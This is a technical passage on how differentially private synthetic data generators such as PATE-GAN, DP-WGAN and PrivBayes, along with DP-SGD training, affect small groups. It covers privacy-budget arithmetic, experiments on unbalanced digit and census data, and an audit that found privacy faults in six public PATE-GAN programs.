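With 100 teachers, λ = 0.1 and l = 8, A is 2 · 0.01 · 72 = 1.44. A vote of 90 to 10 has q = 0.0008, so B is log 1.0048, or about 0.005. A vote of 55 to 45 has q = 0.276, so B is log 2.83, or about 1.04. The close vote therefore adds about 200 times as much to the privacy loss.

| Vote among 100 teachers | Added to α(8) |
|---|---|
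| 50 to 50 | 1.44 |
| 55 to 45 | 1.04 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.60 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.15 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.005 |

Close votes, already the least reliable, thus also use the most privacy budget. The difference in the final ε is smaller than 200 to 1, because log(1/δ) is fixed and the program can choose the l that gives the smallest ε. With δ = 10⁻⁵, a round of 320 labels would use an ε of about 1.2 if every vote split 90 to 10, and about 24 if every vote split 55 to 45.

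These figures use the formula as Jordon and colleagues published it. Its derivation has gaps, and several programs compute it wrongly. These problems matter more for the privacy guarantee than for this comparison.

### How many labels a budget buys

At λ = 0.1, one round of close votes would exceed almost any privacy budget, so practical settings use a much smaller λ, which adds more noise. Among the public implementations that Ganev and colleagues audited, two set λ to 0.001 by default and one to 0.0001. A fourth had a default of 1, which Ganev and colleagues lowered to 0.001 because the program would otherwise have used up its budget within a few rounds.

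At λ = 0.001, A is smaller than B unless the majority is about 5,000 votes or more. With a few hundred teachers, every vote then costs the same, however strongly the teachers agree. The formula gives these limits for δ = 10⁻⁵:

| ε | Labels before training stops | Rounds of 320 labels | Labels on frauds, at the true rate of 0.17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 10,400 | 32 | 18 |
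| 5 | 225,000 | 702 | 390 |
| 15 | 1,540,000 | 4,814 | 2,700 |

The noise in these labels overturns even a unanimous vote of 284 teachers 43% of the time, and the student learns only because errors average out over many labels. A few thousand labels may be enough for ordinary transactions. For frauds, the student would get only 18 labels at ε = 1 and learn almost nothing from them. At ε = 5 it would get about 390, enough to detect a unanimous vote. No realistic budget would let it detect a majority of 147 to 137, because noise overturns that vote 49.75% of the time and averaging out the noise would take tens of thousands of labels on frauds alone.

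A larger ε can therefore help a small group in PATE-GAN by giving the student more labels for samples of that group, but only if the teachers recognise the group and the generator still produces it.

With δ = 10⁻⁵ and l no higher than 100, the fixed term log(1/δ)/l is at least 0.115, so a program that follows the published rule would stop after a single round at any ε below 0.115. This may be why the synthetic data largely preserved the rarer sex only at ε = 0.01 in the tabular experiments.

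### Do small groups use the budget faster?

Records from small groups may use a disproportionate share of the privacy budget, but no one appears to have measured this. The argument is that teachers with few examples of a group disagree about its records, and closer votes use more of the budget. In the idealised card-fraud example, teachers vote 147 to 137 on a fraud. That margin of 10 adds 1.04 to the privacy loss at λ = 0.1 and l = 8, the same as a 55-to-45 vote. If votes on ordinary transactions had a margin of 80, frauds would make up 0.17% of the generated records but 27% of the privacy loss.

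Tran and Fioretto found that noise overturns more votes near the boundary between classes, which gives some indirect support, but they did not measure how much of the budget each group used.

There are two reasons to doubt that small groups use much more than their share of the privacy budget in PATE-GAN. First, as the generator improves, votes on ordinary records also become close and so use more of the budget. Second, at the small values of λ that public programs use, every vote uses the same amount, so a group would use the budget in proportion to its share of the generated records. If small groups did use more, all groups would be affected, because training stops for all of them at once.

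### Ganev's experiment with handwritten digits

The most direct test of ε on group sizes in PATE-GAN is the 2021 study in which the digit 8 disappeared. Ganev capped every digit in the MNIST images at 5,000 examples and then created six unbalanced versions:

- In two versions, the 8 was the minority, cut to 25% or 10% of its size, with the other digits left at 5,000.
- In two, the 8 was the majority, with 5,000 images, and the other nine digits were cut to 25% or 10%.
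- In two mixed versions, the other digits had steadily decreasing sizes, and the 8 was either a minority or a majority class.

Ganev trained PATE-GAN and DP-WGAN at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15 and without noise. Each setting had five generators, and each generator produced five synthetic sets. A logistic regression trained on each synthetic set then classified real test images. The table shows the typical error in the number of images per digit (the root mean square error) for the two most unbalanced versions.

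| Version | Generator | ε = 0.5 | ε = 5 | ε = 15 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cut to 10% | PATE-GAN | 558 | 478 | 489 | 519 |
| 8 cut to 10% | DP-WGAN | 1,902 | 921 | 681 | 303 |
| Others cut to 10% | PATE-GAN | 478 | 777 | 749 | 772 |
| Others cut to 10% | DP-WGAN | 3,049 | 935 | 500 | 242 |

The second table shows the typical loss of recall, in percentage points, compared with a classifier trained on real images. It leaves out digits on which the synthetic data did better.

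| Version | Generator | ε = 0.5 | ε = 5 | ε = 15 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cut to 10% | PATE-GAN | 17.5 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.4 |
| 8 cut to 10% | DP-WGAN | 83.1 | 72.1 | 39.1 | 14.0 |
| Others cut to 10% | PATE-GAN | 15.4 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| Others cut to 10% | DP-WGAN | 81.3 | 73.3 | 58.5 | 51.1 |

Ganev concluded that private training harms small classes with both methods, but much less with PATE-GAN. The evidence is strong at strict budgets. At ε = 0.5, DP-WGAN's classifiers were close to guessing, while PATE-GAN's lost only about 3 points more recall than without noise. In the mixed versions, PATE-GAN's loss was also spread fairly evenly over large and small digits. Without noise, however, DP-WGAN was closer to the real group sizes in all six unbalanced versions. PATE-GAN's advantage on group sizes is that its errors hardly grow as ε shrinks.

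As the privacy budget shrank, DP-WGAN made the digit counts more equal, whereas PATE-GAN made the common digits even more common.

When Ganev cut the digit 8 to 10% of its images, PATE-GAN lost it completely at every privacy budget, and even without noise. This was PATE-GAN's worst failure, but the average recall loss barely reflects it. At ε = 5 the loss was 14.1 points, against 13.6 when the 8 kept 25% of its images and was not lost. The average weights each digit by its share of the real images, and the 8 made up only 1.1% of them after the cut to 10%.

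In the versions where the 8 was the majority, each of the nine small digits also had 500 images, and none of them vanished. Each of the ten teachers had about 50 images of a given small digit in both cases, but the digit's share of the data differed. A lone small digit made up 1.1% of the data, or fewer than one image in a teacher's batch of 64, while each of the nine made up 5.3%, or more than three. A digit's share of the data seems to have mattered more than its number of images, though the nine small digits may also have been easier to learn together, since they share strokes.

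How much recall a digit loses depends on its resemblance to other digits as well as on its class size. When 8 was the majority class, recall fell most for 2, 5 and 9, which Ganev notes look like an 8. Those digits and the 8 also lost the most recall when the classes were equal in size, so class size could not be the cause there.

The number of teachers had a clearer effect on recall than on group sizes. At ε = 5, the recall loss across the six unbalanced versions was 23 to 29 points with one teacher and 11 to 14 points with 10, 50 or 100 teachers.

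### Did noise help?

Ganev found that PATE-GAN's quality improved with a little privacy noise but fell at strict budgets, while DP-WGAN generally got worse as the budget tightened. In the balanced version and all six unbalanced ones, PATE-GAN's error in group sizes was smallest in a run with noise.

The effect is mostly small, and the best budget varied, at 15 in two versions, 5 in three and 0.5 in two. The run without noise was never best, but if all four settings were equally good, that would still happen about 13% of the time. Recall improved by at most half a percentage point, and in two versions it did not improve. The error in sizes differed substantially only in the versions with the 8 as the majority, for example 478 at ε = 0.5 against 772 without noise.

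Ganev explains the difference by saying that teachers trained on different slices learn slightly different things, and that noisy votes keep the student from copying them too closely. The different slices cannot explain it, because the run without noise uses them too. The noise might act as Ganev suggests, but the private runs may also have been shorter. The study does not report how many rounds each run lasted, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

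Later results also cast doubt on whether a larger budget gives better data. Ganev and colleagues ran the six public implementations on brain recordings at budgets from 0.01 to 50. The AUROC of classifiers trained on the synthetic data rose consistently with ε for only two of the six, one of which does not use teachers. For two others it peaked at ε = 1 and then fell to around 0.6, and for the remaining two it fell close to 0.5, the score for random guessing. Ganev and colleagues called this unexpected and suggested overfitting or mode collapse as the cause. They measured overall performance, not performance by group. They also found that every implementation leaked more than its stated ε, so the budgets in Ganev's digit study, which kept the original implementations' settings, may understate the actual privacy loss.

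### When a larger epsilon closes the gap

Raising ε works when noise is what hurts the small group, as it did with the private classifiers trained on the altered Adult table.

It does not work when the generator is too simple for the group or has settled on a structure that suits the majority. Andrey and colleagues show both outcomes with two count-based generators, AIM and MST, on nearly 490,000 American census records containing about ten times as many white as black people. They compared the synthetic and real distributions of every pair of attributes within each group. In the table, 0 means a perfect copy and 100 means no overlap.

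| Generator | Group | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST, one model for everyone | White men | 7.85 | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.55 |
| | Black men | 16.32 | 16.05 | 16.00 | 16.04 |
| AIM, one model for everyone | White men | 2.86 | 1.95 | 2.70 | 3.17 |
| | Black men | 8.60 | 8.22 | 11.04 | 12.03 |
| AIM, one model per group | White men | 2.57 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| | Black men | 8.12 | 4.44 | 2.92 | 2.98 |

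MST's error barely changes with ε because it is limited by the tree MST uses to link attributes, not by the noise. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found a similar limit in classifiers trained on MST's data, which performed well below those trained on real records even when ε rose to 20. With a single AIM model, the difference between the groups grew from 5.7 to 8.9 as the noise disappeared. With a separate model for each group, it shrank from 5.6 at ε = 1 to 1.5 at ε = 100, because each model could fit its own group and noise was the main remaining obstacle.

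PATE-GAN's lost groups look more like the first two cases. A group that is missing from the no-noise run will not return at ε = 15 or ε = 100. A curator can check for this, but choosing ε based on the result also leaks information about the data. Even without that leak, a larger ε gives much weaker privacy. Going from 0.5 to 15 raises the cap on the ratio between the two probabilities in the definition of differential privacy from 1.6 to about 3.3 million.

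### Equal protection, unequal accuracy

Each group's separate AIM model had the same ε, so every person got the same privacy guarantee. But at ε = 1, the error for black men was still three times the error for white men, because the same amount of noise is larger relative to a smaller group's counts.

A curator could instead aim for equal accuracy across groups, but smaller groups would then need a larger ε and so get weaker privacy protection. The relative error of a noisy count is proportional to 1/(ε · group size), so a group one-tenth the size would need ten times the ε to have the same relative error. If the large group had ε = 1, the small group would have ε = 10, and in the worst case an attacker could become almost certain that a particular member of the small group was in the data.

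## Whether PATE-GAN software keeps its privacy promise

PATE-GAN's privacy guarantee holds for a program only if the mathematics behind the algorithm is right and the code follows it exactly. Ganev and colleagues tested six public PATE-GAN programs and found that none kept to its stated ε. The experiments on small groups used software of this kind, so these faults limit what those experiments can show.

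### Six programs and one set of published scores

The team ran the programs on the 2019 paper's four public data sets, mostly with default settings, and trained the same 12 types of classifier on the output. The table gives the number of privacy faults the team found in each program and the program's score on card fraud at ε = 1, for which the 2019 paper reported 0.8737.

| Program | Released by | What the teachers train on | Privacy faults | AUROC on card fraud |
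|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 code | PATE-GAN's inventors | No teachers; one discriminator trains on all records | 6 | 0.5000 |
| 2021 code | Some of the inventors | All teachers train on the same slice | 3 | 0.5000 |
| synthcity | Some of the inventors | Each teacher eventually trains on all records | 3 | 0.5172 |
| Turing | Alan Turing Institute | No teachers; one discriminator trains on all records | 4 | 0.5000 |
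| Borealis | Borealis AI | Separate slices, as intended | 2 | 0.6300 |
| SmartNoise | OpenDP | Separate slices, as intended | 1 | 0.7358 |

Ganev and colleagues measure each shortfall as a percentage of the published score's lead over random guessing. On the card fraud data, the published score beat random guessing by 0.374 and SmartNoise's beat it by 0.236, a shortfall of 37%. The average shortfall across the four data sets ranged from 25% for the 2019 code to 77% for the Turing code, and 21 of the 24 scores were below the published ones.

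The 25% figure depends on an odd calculation. The published averages match a formula that divides losses by the score's margin above 0.5 but divides gains by the whole score. The 2019 code scored 0.834 on spoken letters, far above the paper's 0.640. If gains were also divided by the margin above 0.5, that code's average would be 3% above the paper's, even though it failed completely on card fraud. This change would barely affect the figure for Borealis and would not affect the other four programs.

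The test was lenient in that the team kept each classifier's best score from 25 synthetic files, so a typical file would do worse. But it was also harder than the 2019 test, since even classifiers trained on the real card transactions averaged only 0.8176, compared with 0.9438 in 2019. The team attributes this difference to how the two studies split and scaled the data, so part of the card-fraud gap may not come from the PATE-GAN code. Using the paper's own network sizes and training settings lowered the scores by another 17.5% on average.

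The AUROC also makes the better programs look more useful than they are. When only 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, a classifier can rank most frauds above most ordinary transactions and still raise mostly false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve accounts for these false alarms, and random guessing scores only 0.0017, the fraud rate. Classifiers trained on SmartNoise's data averaged 0.117 on this measure, compared with 0.548 for those trained on real data.

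### The rare class that came back through a leak

The 2019 code takes the number of records in each class as input and reproduces those counts exactly in the synthetic data. Ganev and colleagues regarded this as a privacy leak and ran the code without the counts. On the card fraud data, all 12 classifiers then scored exactly 0.5000, even though the team picked the best of 25 files for each. The most likely explanation is that the files contained no frauds, so the classifiers gave every transaction the same score. With the exact counts, the average score rose to 0.8760, almost the same as the published 0.8737.

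The 2019 code has no teachers and does not track the privacy budget it uses. Run with exact class counts, it came closer to the paper's results than any other program, falling 3.3% short on average across all four data sets by the team's measure. This suggests, but does not prove, that the 2019 scores came from similar runs.

Reproducing the exact number of frauds in the synthetic file breaks differential privacy at any ε. The training data in this test held about 394 frauds, and removing one would reduce the synthetic file's count to 393. The probability that the file contains 394 frauds is therefore 1 with that record and 0 without it. Differential privacy would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which no ε can satisfy. An attacker who knew every other record could tell whether the last one was a fraud. The guarantee is supposed to hold even against such an attacker, though few attackers know that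 much.

The leak was also unnecessary. A noisy count at ε = 0.1 has a typical error of 14, under 4% of the 394 frauds, so the generator could produce about the right number of frauds without revealing the exact count. But the 2019 code also trained its single discriminator directly on every fraud, so the score of 0.8760 does not show how realistic the frauds would be in a private version.

### How an audit turns attack errors into a bound on epsilon

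An audit runs a membership inference attack many times and compares the attacker's success rate with the limit that ε sets. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes this as inverting the guarantee. Differential privacy limits the attacker's success for a given ε, so the observed success rate gives a lower bound on the program's real ε.

As in Yao and colleagues' experiments, the auditor trains many generators with and without a target record, and the attacker guesses from each synthetic file whether the target was there. Let α be the rate at which the attacker says "yes" when the target was absent, and β the rate at which the attacker says "no" when it was present. In the definition of differential privacy, take S to be the set of files that make the attacker say "yes". Then

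1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ, and therefore ε ≥ log((1 − β − δ) / α)

Swapping the roles of the two data sets gives a second bound with α and β exchanged, and the auditor keeps the larger.

At ε = 1, an attacker with equal error rates can be right at most 73% of the time. Suppose an attacker is right 90% of the time, with 40 errors in 400 trials of each kind. Putting these error rates directly into the formula gives log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. But 400 trials give only a rough estimate of an error rate, so the auditor uses the highest rates consistent with the results at 95% confidence, here about 13.4%. The lower bound on ε is then 1.9, which still rules out ε = 1.

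Ganev and colleagues had 400 test runs of each kind. Even if an attacker made no mistakes in those runs, its true error rate could be as high as 0.92%, so the bound could not exceed about 4.7. A low bound would not have shown that a program kept its privacy promise, since a better attack might have succeeded.

The team ran two attacks on each program at ε = 1 and λ = 0.001. The first used the cervical cancer data, which contains the medical histories of 858 women. From the 64 records furthest from the rest, the researchers chose the target that was easiest to identify in short trial attacks. The attacker summarised each column of the synthetic file by its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, and used a random forest to make the guess. The second attack used an artificial worst case of four identical records (0, 0, 0) and a target (1, 1, 1), and counted how often each of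 the eight possible records appeared. Each attack on each program required training 2,000 generators, or 24,000 in all.

Both attacks gave bounds well above 1 for all six programs. The first result is more serious for users, because the data were real and the attacker saw only what a recipient of the synthetic file would see. An earlier test of the 2019 code, in *Synthetic Data -- Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, had found more leakage than the stated privacy budget allows but did not identify the cause. Neither new attack measures the risk to an ordinary patient in a large table, because the targets were extreme by design and the programs had only two or five teachers.

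### What was wrong in the code

This kind of attack shows that a program leaks, but not why. Ganev and colleagues therefore logged which records each teacher received, tracked the running privacy budget and read the code. They found 19 privacy violations and 5 other bugs.

The 2019 code and the Turing code do not implement PATE. Each trains a single discriminator on all the data for a fixed number of steps (by default, 10,000 in the 2019 code and 100 in the Turing code), and neither tracks how much of the privacy budget it uses. Both add Gaussian noise, but errors in a formula involving δ make them understate how much one record can affect the result. The 2019 code uses Python's ^ operator, which compares the bits of two numbers, instead of raising a number to a power.

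The 2021 code splits the data, but an indexing error sends the last slice to every teacher. For card fraud, the team used about 45 teachers with 5,000 records each, so all 45 trained on the same nine or so frauds, and about 385 others had no influence on the generator. Identical teachers always agree, so this program cannot produce the close votes that would put small groups at risk. The privacy failure affects people in the last slice, who can each change every vote instead of one, while people outside it barely affect the output.

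The same program also adds noise of the wrong scale, λ instead of 1/λ. At λ = 0.001, the setting in the audit, the privacy accounting is based on noise of scale 1,000, but the program adds noise of scale 0.001, a million times less. At the program's default of λ = 1 the two scales are equal, but the program would then use up its privacy budget within a few rounds.

In synthcity, each teacher draws new records in every round and eventually trains on the whole dataset, so one person can affect every teacher. This may help small groups, because no teacher is permanently without their members. Each teacher is still poorly trained at any given moment, because it starts from scratch in each round with only that round's sample. An indexing error in the privacy accountant also makes synthcity severely underestimate the ε it has used.

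Borealis and SmartNoise are closest to the published algorithm. Both train their teachers on separate slices of the data, but their accountants leave out a logarithm and so overestimate ε, reporting about six times the 2021 code's figure after 1,000 rounds. Training therefore stops before the privacy budget is used up. This probably harms small groups, which already receive the fewest labels, but overestimating ε cannot by itself cause a leak.

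The 2019 code, the 2021 code, synthcity and Borealis also take each column's minimum and maximum from the real data without adding noise, which directly exposes people with unusual values. If the oldest patient in a file is 104, the synthetic ages may run up to 104, and they would stop lower without that patient. This fault may explain much of the leakage found by the first attack, which used column minima and maxima and targeted an outlier. The audit did not measure each fault's contribution separately.

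### Gaps in the paper's own analysis

Some of these errors come from the 2019 paper. In one passage, the vote noise has scale λ and uses a privacy budget of 1/λ per label, but the accountant's formulas come from PATE, where the scale is 1/λ. A programmer who followed the text for the noise and the formulas for the accountant would make the same mistake as the 2021 code. The passage's budget figure is also half what it should be, since noise of scale λ uses up to 2/λ per label.

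The accountant has a second problem. PATE's theorem allows a smaller charge for votes with a clear majority only if the probability q that noise overturns the majority satisfies

q < (e^(2λ) − 1) / (e^(4λ) − 1)

Jordon and colleagues left this condition out. With two classes, it fails at every λ for votes with a margin of two or less, which are the votes a single teacher can tie or reverse. For these votes at λ = 1, the published formula divides by zero or by a negative number, and the result is not a valid bound.

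The third gap is that PATE-GAN publishes ε without adding noise to it. The accountant uses the actual votes to calculate how much of the privacy budget has been spent, so the final ε depends on the private data and reveals something about them. PATE's code adds noise to ε before releasing it.

The last two gaps matter little at λ = 0.001 with a handful of teachers. Every label then uses the same amount of privacy budget, which does not depend on the missing condition or on how the teachers voted. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the differences between PATE-GAN and PATE may explain why Borealis and SmartNoise failed the audit, but this is hard to reconcile with the settings they used. Borealis also reads the column bounds from the real data, which could explain its failure, but SmartNoise has no other listed fault. In the accuracy tests, the team treated the column bounds as public so that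 SmartNoise would not use privacy budget to estimate them. If they did the same in the audit, the bounds alone could have revealed an extreme target. If not, SmartNoise probably has a fault that the team did not identify.

### Repairs

Ganev and colleagues reported the faults to the maintainers in June 2024, by email and in 11 GitHub issues that identified the relevant lines of code and suggested fixes. By February 2025 the maintainers had fixed none of them, and it is unclear whether they have since. The synthcity documentation lists defaults of ε = 1 and ten teachers for PATE-GAN and includes no warning. It also lists boosted decision trees as the default teacher, whereas the audit describes logistic regression, so the program may have changed, but a different type of teacher would not correct the data split or the accountant.

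Other privacy software has also broken its privacy promise. Cebere and colleagues checked 12 privacy libraries in 2026 and found 13 violations. They did not test any PATE-GAN program, but they found two faults in synthcity's version of PrivBayes, one of which can reduce the noise to zero. They also found that the logistic regression in Diffprivlib, IBM's privacy library, takes its list of classes from the private data. If a class has only one member, the list reveals whether that person is present.

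### Which program each group study used

The faults affect the evidence on small groups differently depending on the program behind each study.

| Study | Program | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ganev and colleagues (2022), three tables | Very probably the 2019 code | The paper links to the same code folder |
| Ganev (2021), handwritten digits | Not the 2019 code | The study varied the number of teachers |
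| Qian and colleagues; Callender and colleagues | Possibly synthcity | An inventor of PATE-GAN who helped to write synthcity co-authored both |
| Pereira and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Not established | |

The 2022 study is the main source for the claim that PATE-GAN enlarges large groups. It links to an earlier version of the folder that holds the 2019 code, so it probably used that code, though this is not certain. If it did, the program had no teachers, and its run without noise was close to an ordinary GAN. Thin data slices, close votes and a student without access to real data then could not have caused small groups to shrink in the study's tables. The best explanation would be a general weakness of GANs on unbalanced data, such as mode collapse.

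The 2019 code trains for a fixed number of steps, so ε in that study presumably set the amount of noise, not the length of training. If so, early stopping can't explain why the rarer sex kept its share at ε = 0.01. Heavy noise that scattered the shares more or less at random would fit the code better.

The finding most in doubt is that classifiers trained on PATE-GAN's data beat private classifiers at the same ε. The private classifiers, from Diffprivlib, had a budget that covered their whole training, but the 2019 code did not track its budget over thousands of steps. PATE-GAN may have won only because it protected people less. The comparison with PrivBayes was uneven in the same way, since the 2022 team fixed a privacy bug in the PrivBayes package before using it. The flaw in Diffprivlib's class list hardly matters in the Diffprivlib comparison, because both classes in Adult and Texas have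 thousands of members.

If the digit study used the 2021 code, a run with ten "teachers" in effect had one teacher trained on a tenth of the data. The digit 8 would still have disappeared from the output, but that would not show how teachers with different slices of the data vote. If the two health studies ran synthcity with the faults that the audit found, their stated ε = 1 would be too low.

The measured group sizes are still valid descriptions of what the software produced. They matter in practice because the synthcity and SmartNoise libraries each have more than 4,500 downloads a month. The studies cannot support a curve that relates harm to ε, however, because the plotted ε did not match the protection that people received. Where a program added too little noise, a correct one would add more at the same ε and would probably harm small groups more than the studies report.

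Correct code could also help small groups. On card fraud, Borealis and SmartNoise were the only programs to score clearly above chance without the class counts, and the only ones to give each teacher its own slice of the data, with about nine frauds in each. Ganev and colleagues see this as support for earlier claims that PATE harms small classes less than other private training does. But Borealis and SmartNoise are also the only two that use neural networks as teachers, so it is unclear whether the separate slices or the stronger teachers preserved the class.

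## How other private training methods affect small groups

PATE-GAN adds noise to votes, while most other private generators add it to gradients, the signals that train a neural network, or to counts taken from the real data. Small groups tend to lose more accuracy than large ones in all these methods, but for different reasons.

### Clipping and noise in DP-SGD

DP-SGD trains a neural network directly on the private records, without teachers. In ordinary training, the program takes a batch of records and computes a gradient g for each, which shows how the error on that record changes with each of the network's weights. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD first shortens every gradient longer than a fixed length C, then adds noise to the sum:

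clipped gradient = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

update = (sum of clipped gradients + Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC) / batch size

Here ‖g‖ is the length of g, and σ sets the amount of noise. Clipping ensures that one record can change the sum by at most C. Without it, an unusual record could change the sum by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide its effect.

Clipping shortens gradients most for the records on which the network makes the largest errors, because those records have the longest gradients. They are often rare records, since the network has too few examples to learn them quickly, but they can also be difficult records from a large group.

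In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the digit 8 in the MNIST training set from 5,851 images to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. At the start of training without clipping or noise, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the well-represented digits. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of C = 1 would shrink one of length 12 to a twelfth of its length and one of length 3 to a third.

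Noise then hurts the 8s more because a batch contains so few of them. A batch of 256 images has about 28 examples of the digit 2 but only two or three of the 8. With C = 1 and σ = 0.8, the 2s can move the sum by at most 28 in any direction and the 8s by about 2.3, while the noise has a typical size of 0.8 in every direction. The signal can therefore be up to 35 times as large as the noise for the 2s but only about 3 times as large for the 8s.

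### Which groups lost accuracy

At ε = 6.23 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private network classified 98% of the 2s correctly but only 77% of the 8s. Without privacy, the figures were 99% and 97%. Clipping alone and noise alone each reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%, so combining them did much more damage. The researchers conjecture that without clipping, gradients from the 8s are large enough to outweigh the noise, and that without noise, clipped gradients can still adjust weights that the other digits do not affect.

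Larger batches narrowed the gap but used more of the privacy budget. Longer training did not close it. The team found similar patterns in other tasks:

| Task | Large group | Small group | ε | Effect of private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from photographs | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | Target below 10 | Larger loss on darker-skinned faces |
| Mood of tweets | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | Almost no loss on the large group, a much larger one on the small group |
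| Type of animal or plant | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fish | 4.67 | Almost no loss on large classes, a large one on small classes |

Two of these tests provide limited evidence. The 5,000 test photographs had the same mix as the training data, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned faces, and one changed prediction moved that group's accuracy by more than a percentage point. In the tweet task, the team marked 90% of the tweets with an emoji that revealed the correct answer, because the private network otherwise learned too slowly. The experiment therefore shows that the network learned an artificial cue less well from a small group, which may not hold for ordinary language.

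A group's size did not fully determine how much accuracy it lost under private training. Reptiles were a fairly small class, yet the private and non-private networks both recognised them well. A private model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts did worse than the non-private one for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. It did better for users with very small vocabularies because it mostly predicted very common words.

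Some later results are more encouraging. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, private classifiers for chest X-rays nearly matched non-private ones after pre-training on public images, and privacy does not necessarily worsen disparities. But public pre-training alone is not enough to prevent disparities, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face classifiers also started from a network trained on public images.

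### When clipping changes the direction

Clipping long gradients slows learning from them and can also change the direction of the update. Suppose a batch contains ten common records whose gradients have length 1 and point east, and one rare record whose gradient has length 10 and points north. Their sum points north-east, so the update helps both groups. Clipping at C = 1 shortens only the rare gradient, and the sum then points 6 degrees north of east. The update now does almost nothing for the rare record, and a larger step would not correct its direction. If this happens in every batch, the error accumulates, whereas random noise tends to cancel out over many updates.

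Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues tested whether this change of direction matters more than the loss of length in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022). They trained two networks, without adding noise, on a version of MNIST with few 8s. The network whose updates had the correct direction but the clipped length classified 99.0% of the 2s and 93.5% of the 8s correctly. The network whose updates had the correct length but the clipped direction classified 96.8% of the 2s and 84.1% of the 8s correctly.

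Their remedy multiplies all gradients in a batch by the same factor, which keeps the direction of their sum. The factor is C/Z, where Z should be at least the length of the longest gradient. The method adjusts Z during training, using a noisy count of the gradients whose length is near or above Z, and clips any gradient longer than Z. It does not require knowing who belongs to which group.

The table shows accuracy on MNIST at ε = 5.90 and on photographs of celebrities at ε = 2.49. The network predicted the gender of the people in the photographs, which was harder for the few who wore glasses.

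| Training | Digit 2 | Digit 8 | Without glasses | With glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| DP-SGD with common scaling | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Common scaling cut the excess loss on the 8s from 49 points to 13, and on faces with glasses from 6.4 to 3.6. Accuracy improved for every group in the table, but accuracy on the 8s was still 19 points lower than in the network trained without privacy. Esipova and colleagues warn that the method only limits the harm that privacy adds, and does not correct a model that was already unfair.

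The size of the harm varies greatly between experiments. DP-SGD's accuracy on the 8s was 77% in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment and 26% in Esipova and colleagues', although ε was almost the same and the 8s made up about 1% of the images in both. The two teams used different networks and training settings. Groups of equal size can also be harmed unequally. When Esipova and colleagues trained on a version of Adult with as many women as men, clipping still increased the error for one sex more than for the other.

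### Votes against gradients in classifiers

PATE does not clip gradients or add noise while the teachers train. In *DP-SGD vs PATE: Which Has Less Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy?*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) compared it with DP-SGD by training classifiers on MNIST with 500 images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of each other digit, at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15. PATE, with 50 teachers, was roughly twice as accurate as DP-SGD on the 8s at each budget, and its accuracy on them varied less between runs.

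The advantage disappeared on a harder task, classifying photographs of house numbers. The digit 8 had 2,500 training images and the other digits had 5,000 each, a milder imbalance than in MNIST. At ε = 5 and 8, both methods classified fewer than 5% of the 8s correctly, which is worse than random guessing among the ten digits.

The number of teachers also mattered, and ten worked best. With 250 teachers on MNIST, each had two images of the 8, and accuracy on that digit fell close to zero. The same happened with 100 teachers on the house numbers, although each had about 25 images of the 8. These results support the earlier argument that giving each teacher a small share of the data can harm a small group. The student here trained on real images, so a generator's failure to produce the digit cannot be the cause.

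PATE-GAN's student has no such public images, so PATE's better results for rare classes in classification do not show that PATE-GAN preserves rare groups.

### From private classifiers to private images

DP-WGAN applies DP-SGD to its discriminator. If clipping makes the discriminator worse at judging rare records, its feedback to the generator on those records is probably worse too. Esipova and colleagues tested classifiers rather than GANs, so this effect remains unproved for GANs.

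In Ganev's digit experiments, when some digits had fewer examples than others, DP-WGAN at ε = 15 lost more recall on the less common ones. However, the digit counts in its output became more equal as the privacy budget shrank. Heavy noise would cause this if it left the discriminator with little information about how common each digit was.

The evidence on other synthetic images is harder to interpret. *Can You Fake It Until You Make It?* (Cheng, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2021) studied classifiers trained on private synthetic images, and later papers describe its results differently. According to Ganev and colleagues, the classifiers lost much of their accuracy and depended more on the majority group, but measures of unfairness between groups did not get worse. *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models Trained on Private Tabular Synthetic Data* (2021), an earlier paper by Pereira's team,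 cites the study as evidence that such images can increase disparities. The choice of measure may explain the difference, since a classifier that gets worse for everyone can have small gaps between groups. The study used one generator and balanced data, so it could not show what happens to a group with few images.

### How negative counts enlarge small groups

PrivBayes builds its records from noisy counts of linked columns. In an example from Bao, Xiao and colleagues, who adapted PrivBayes for a NIST competition, schooling depends on age and income depends on schooling. The program therefore makes one noisy table for age and schooling and another for schooling and income. To make a record, it draws an age, then a level of schooling for that age, then an income for that schooling. Small tables keep the counts large relative to the noise.

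Some noisy counts are negative, and PrivBayes sets these to zero. This raises small counts on average. If the true count is 5, noise of +20 gives 25 but noise of −20 gives 0 instead of −15, so the two errors no longer cancel. McGlinchey and Mason (2021), in *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy*, give the average for a true count q and noise of scale b:

average count = q + (b/2) · e^(−q/b)

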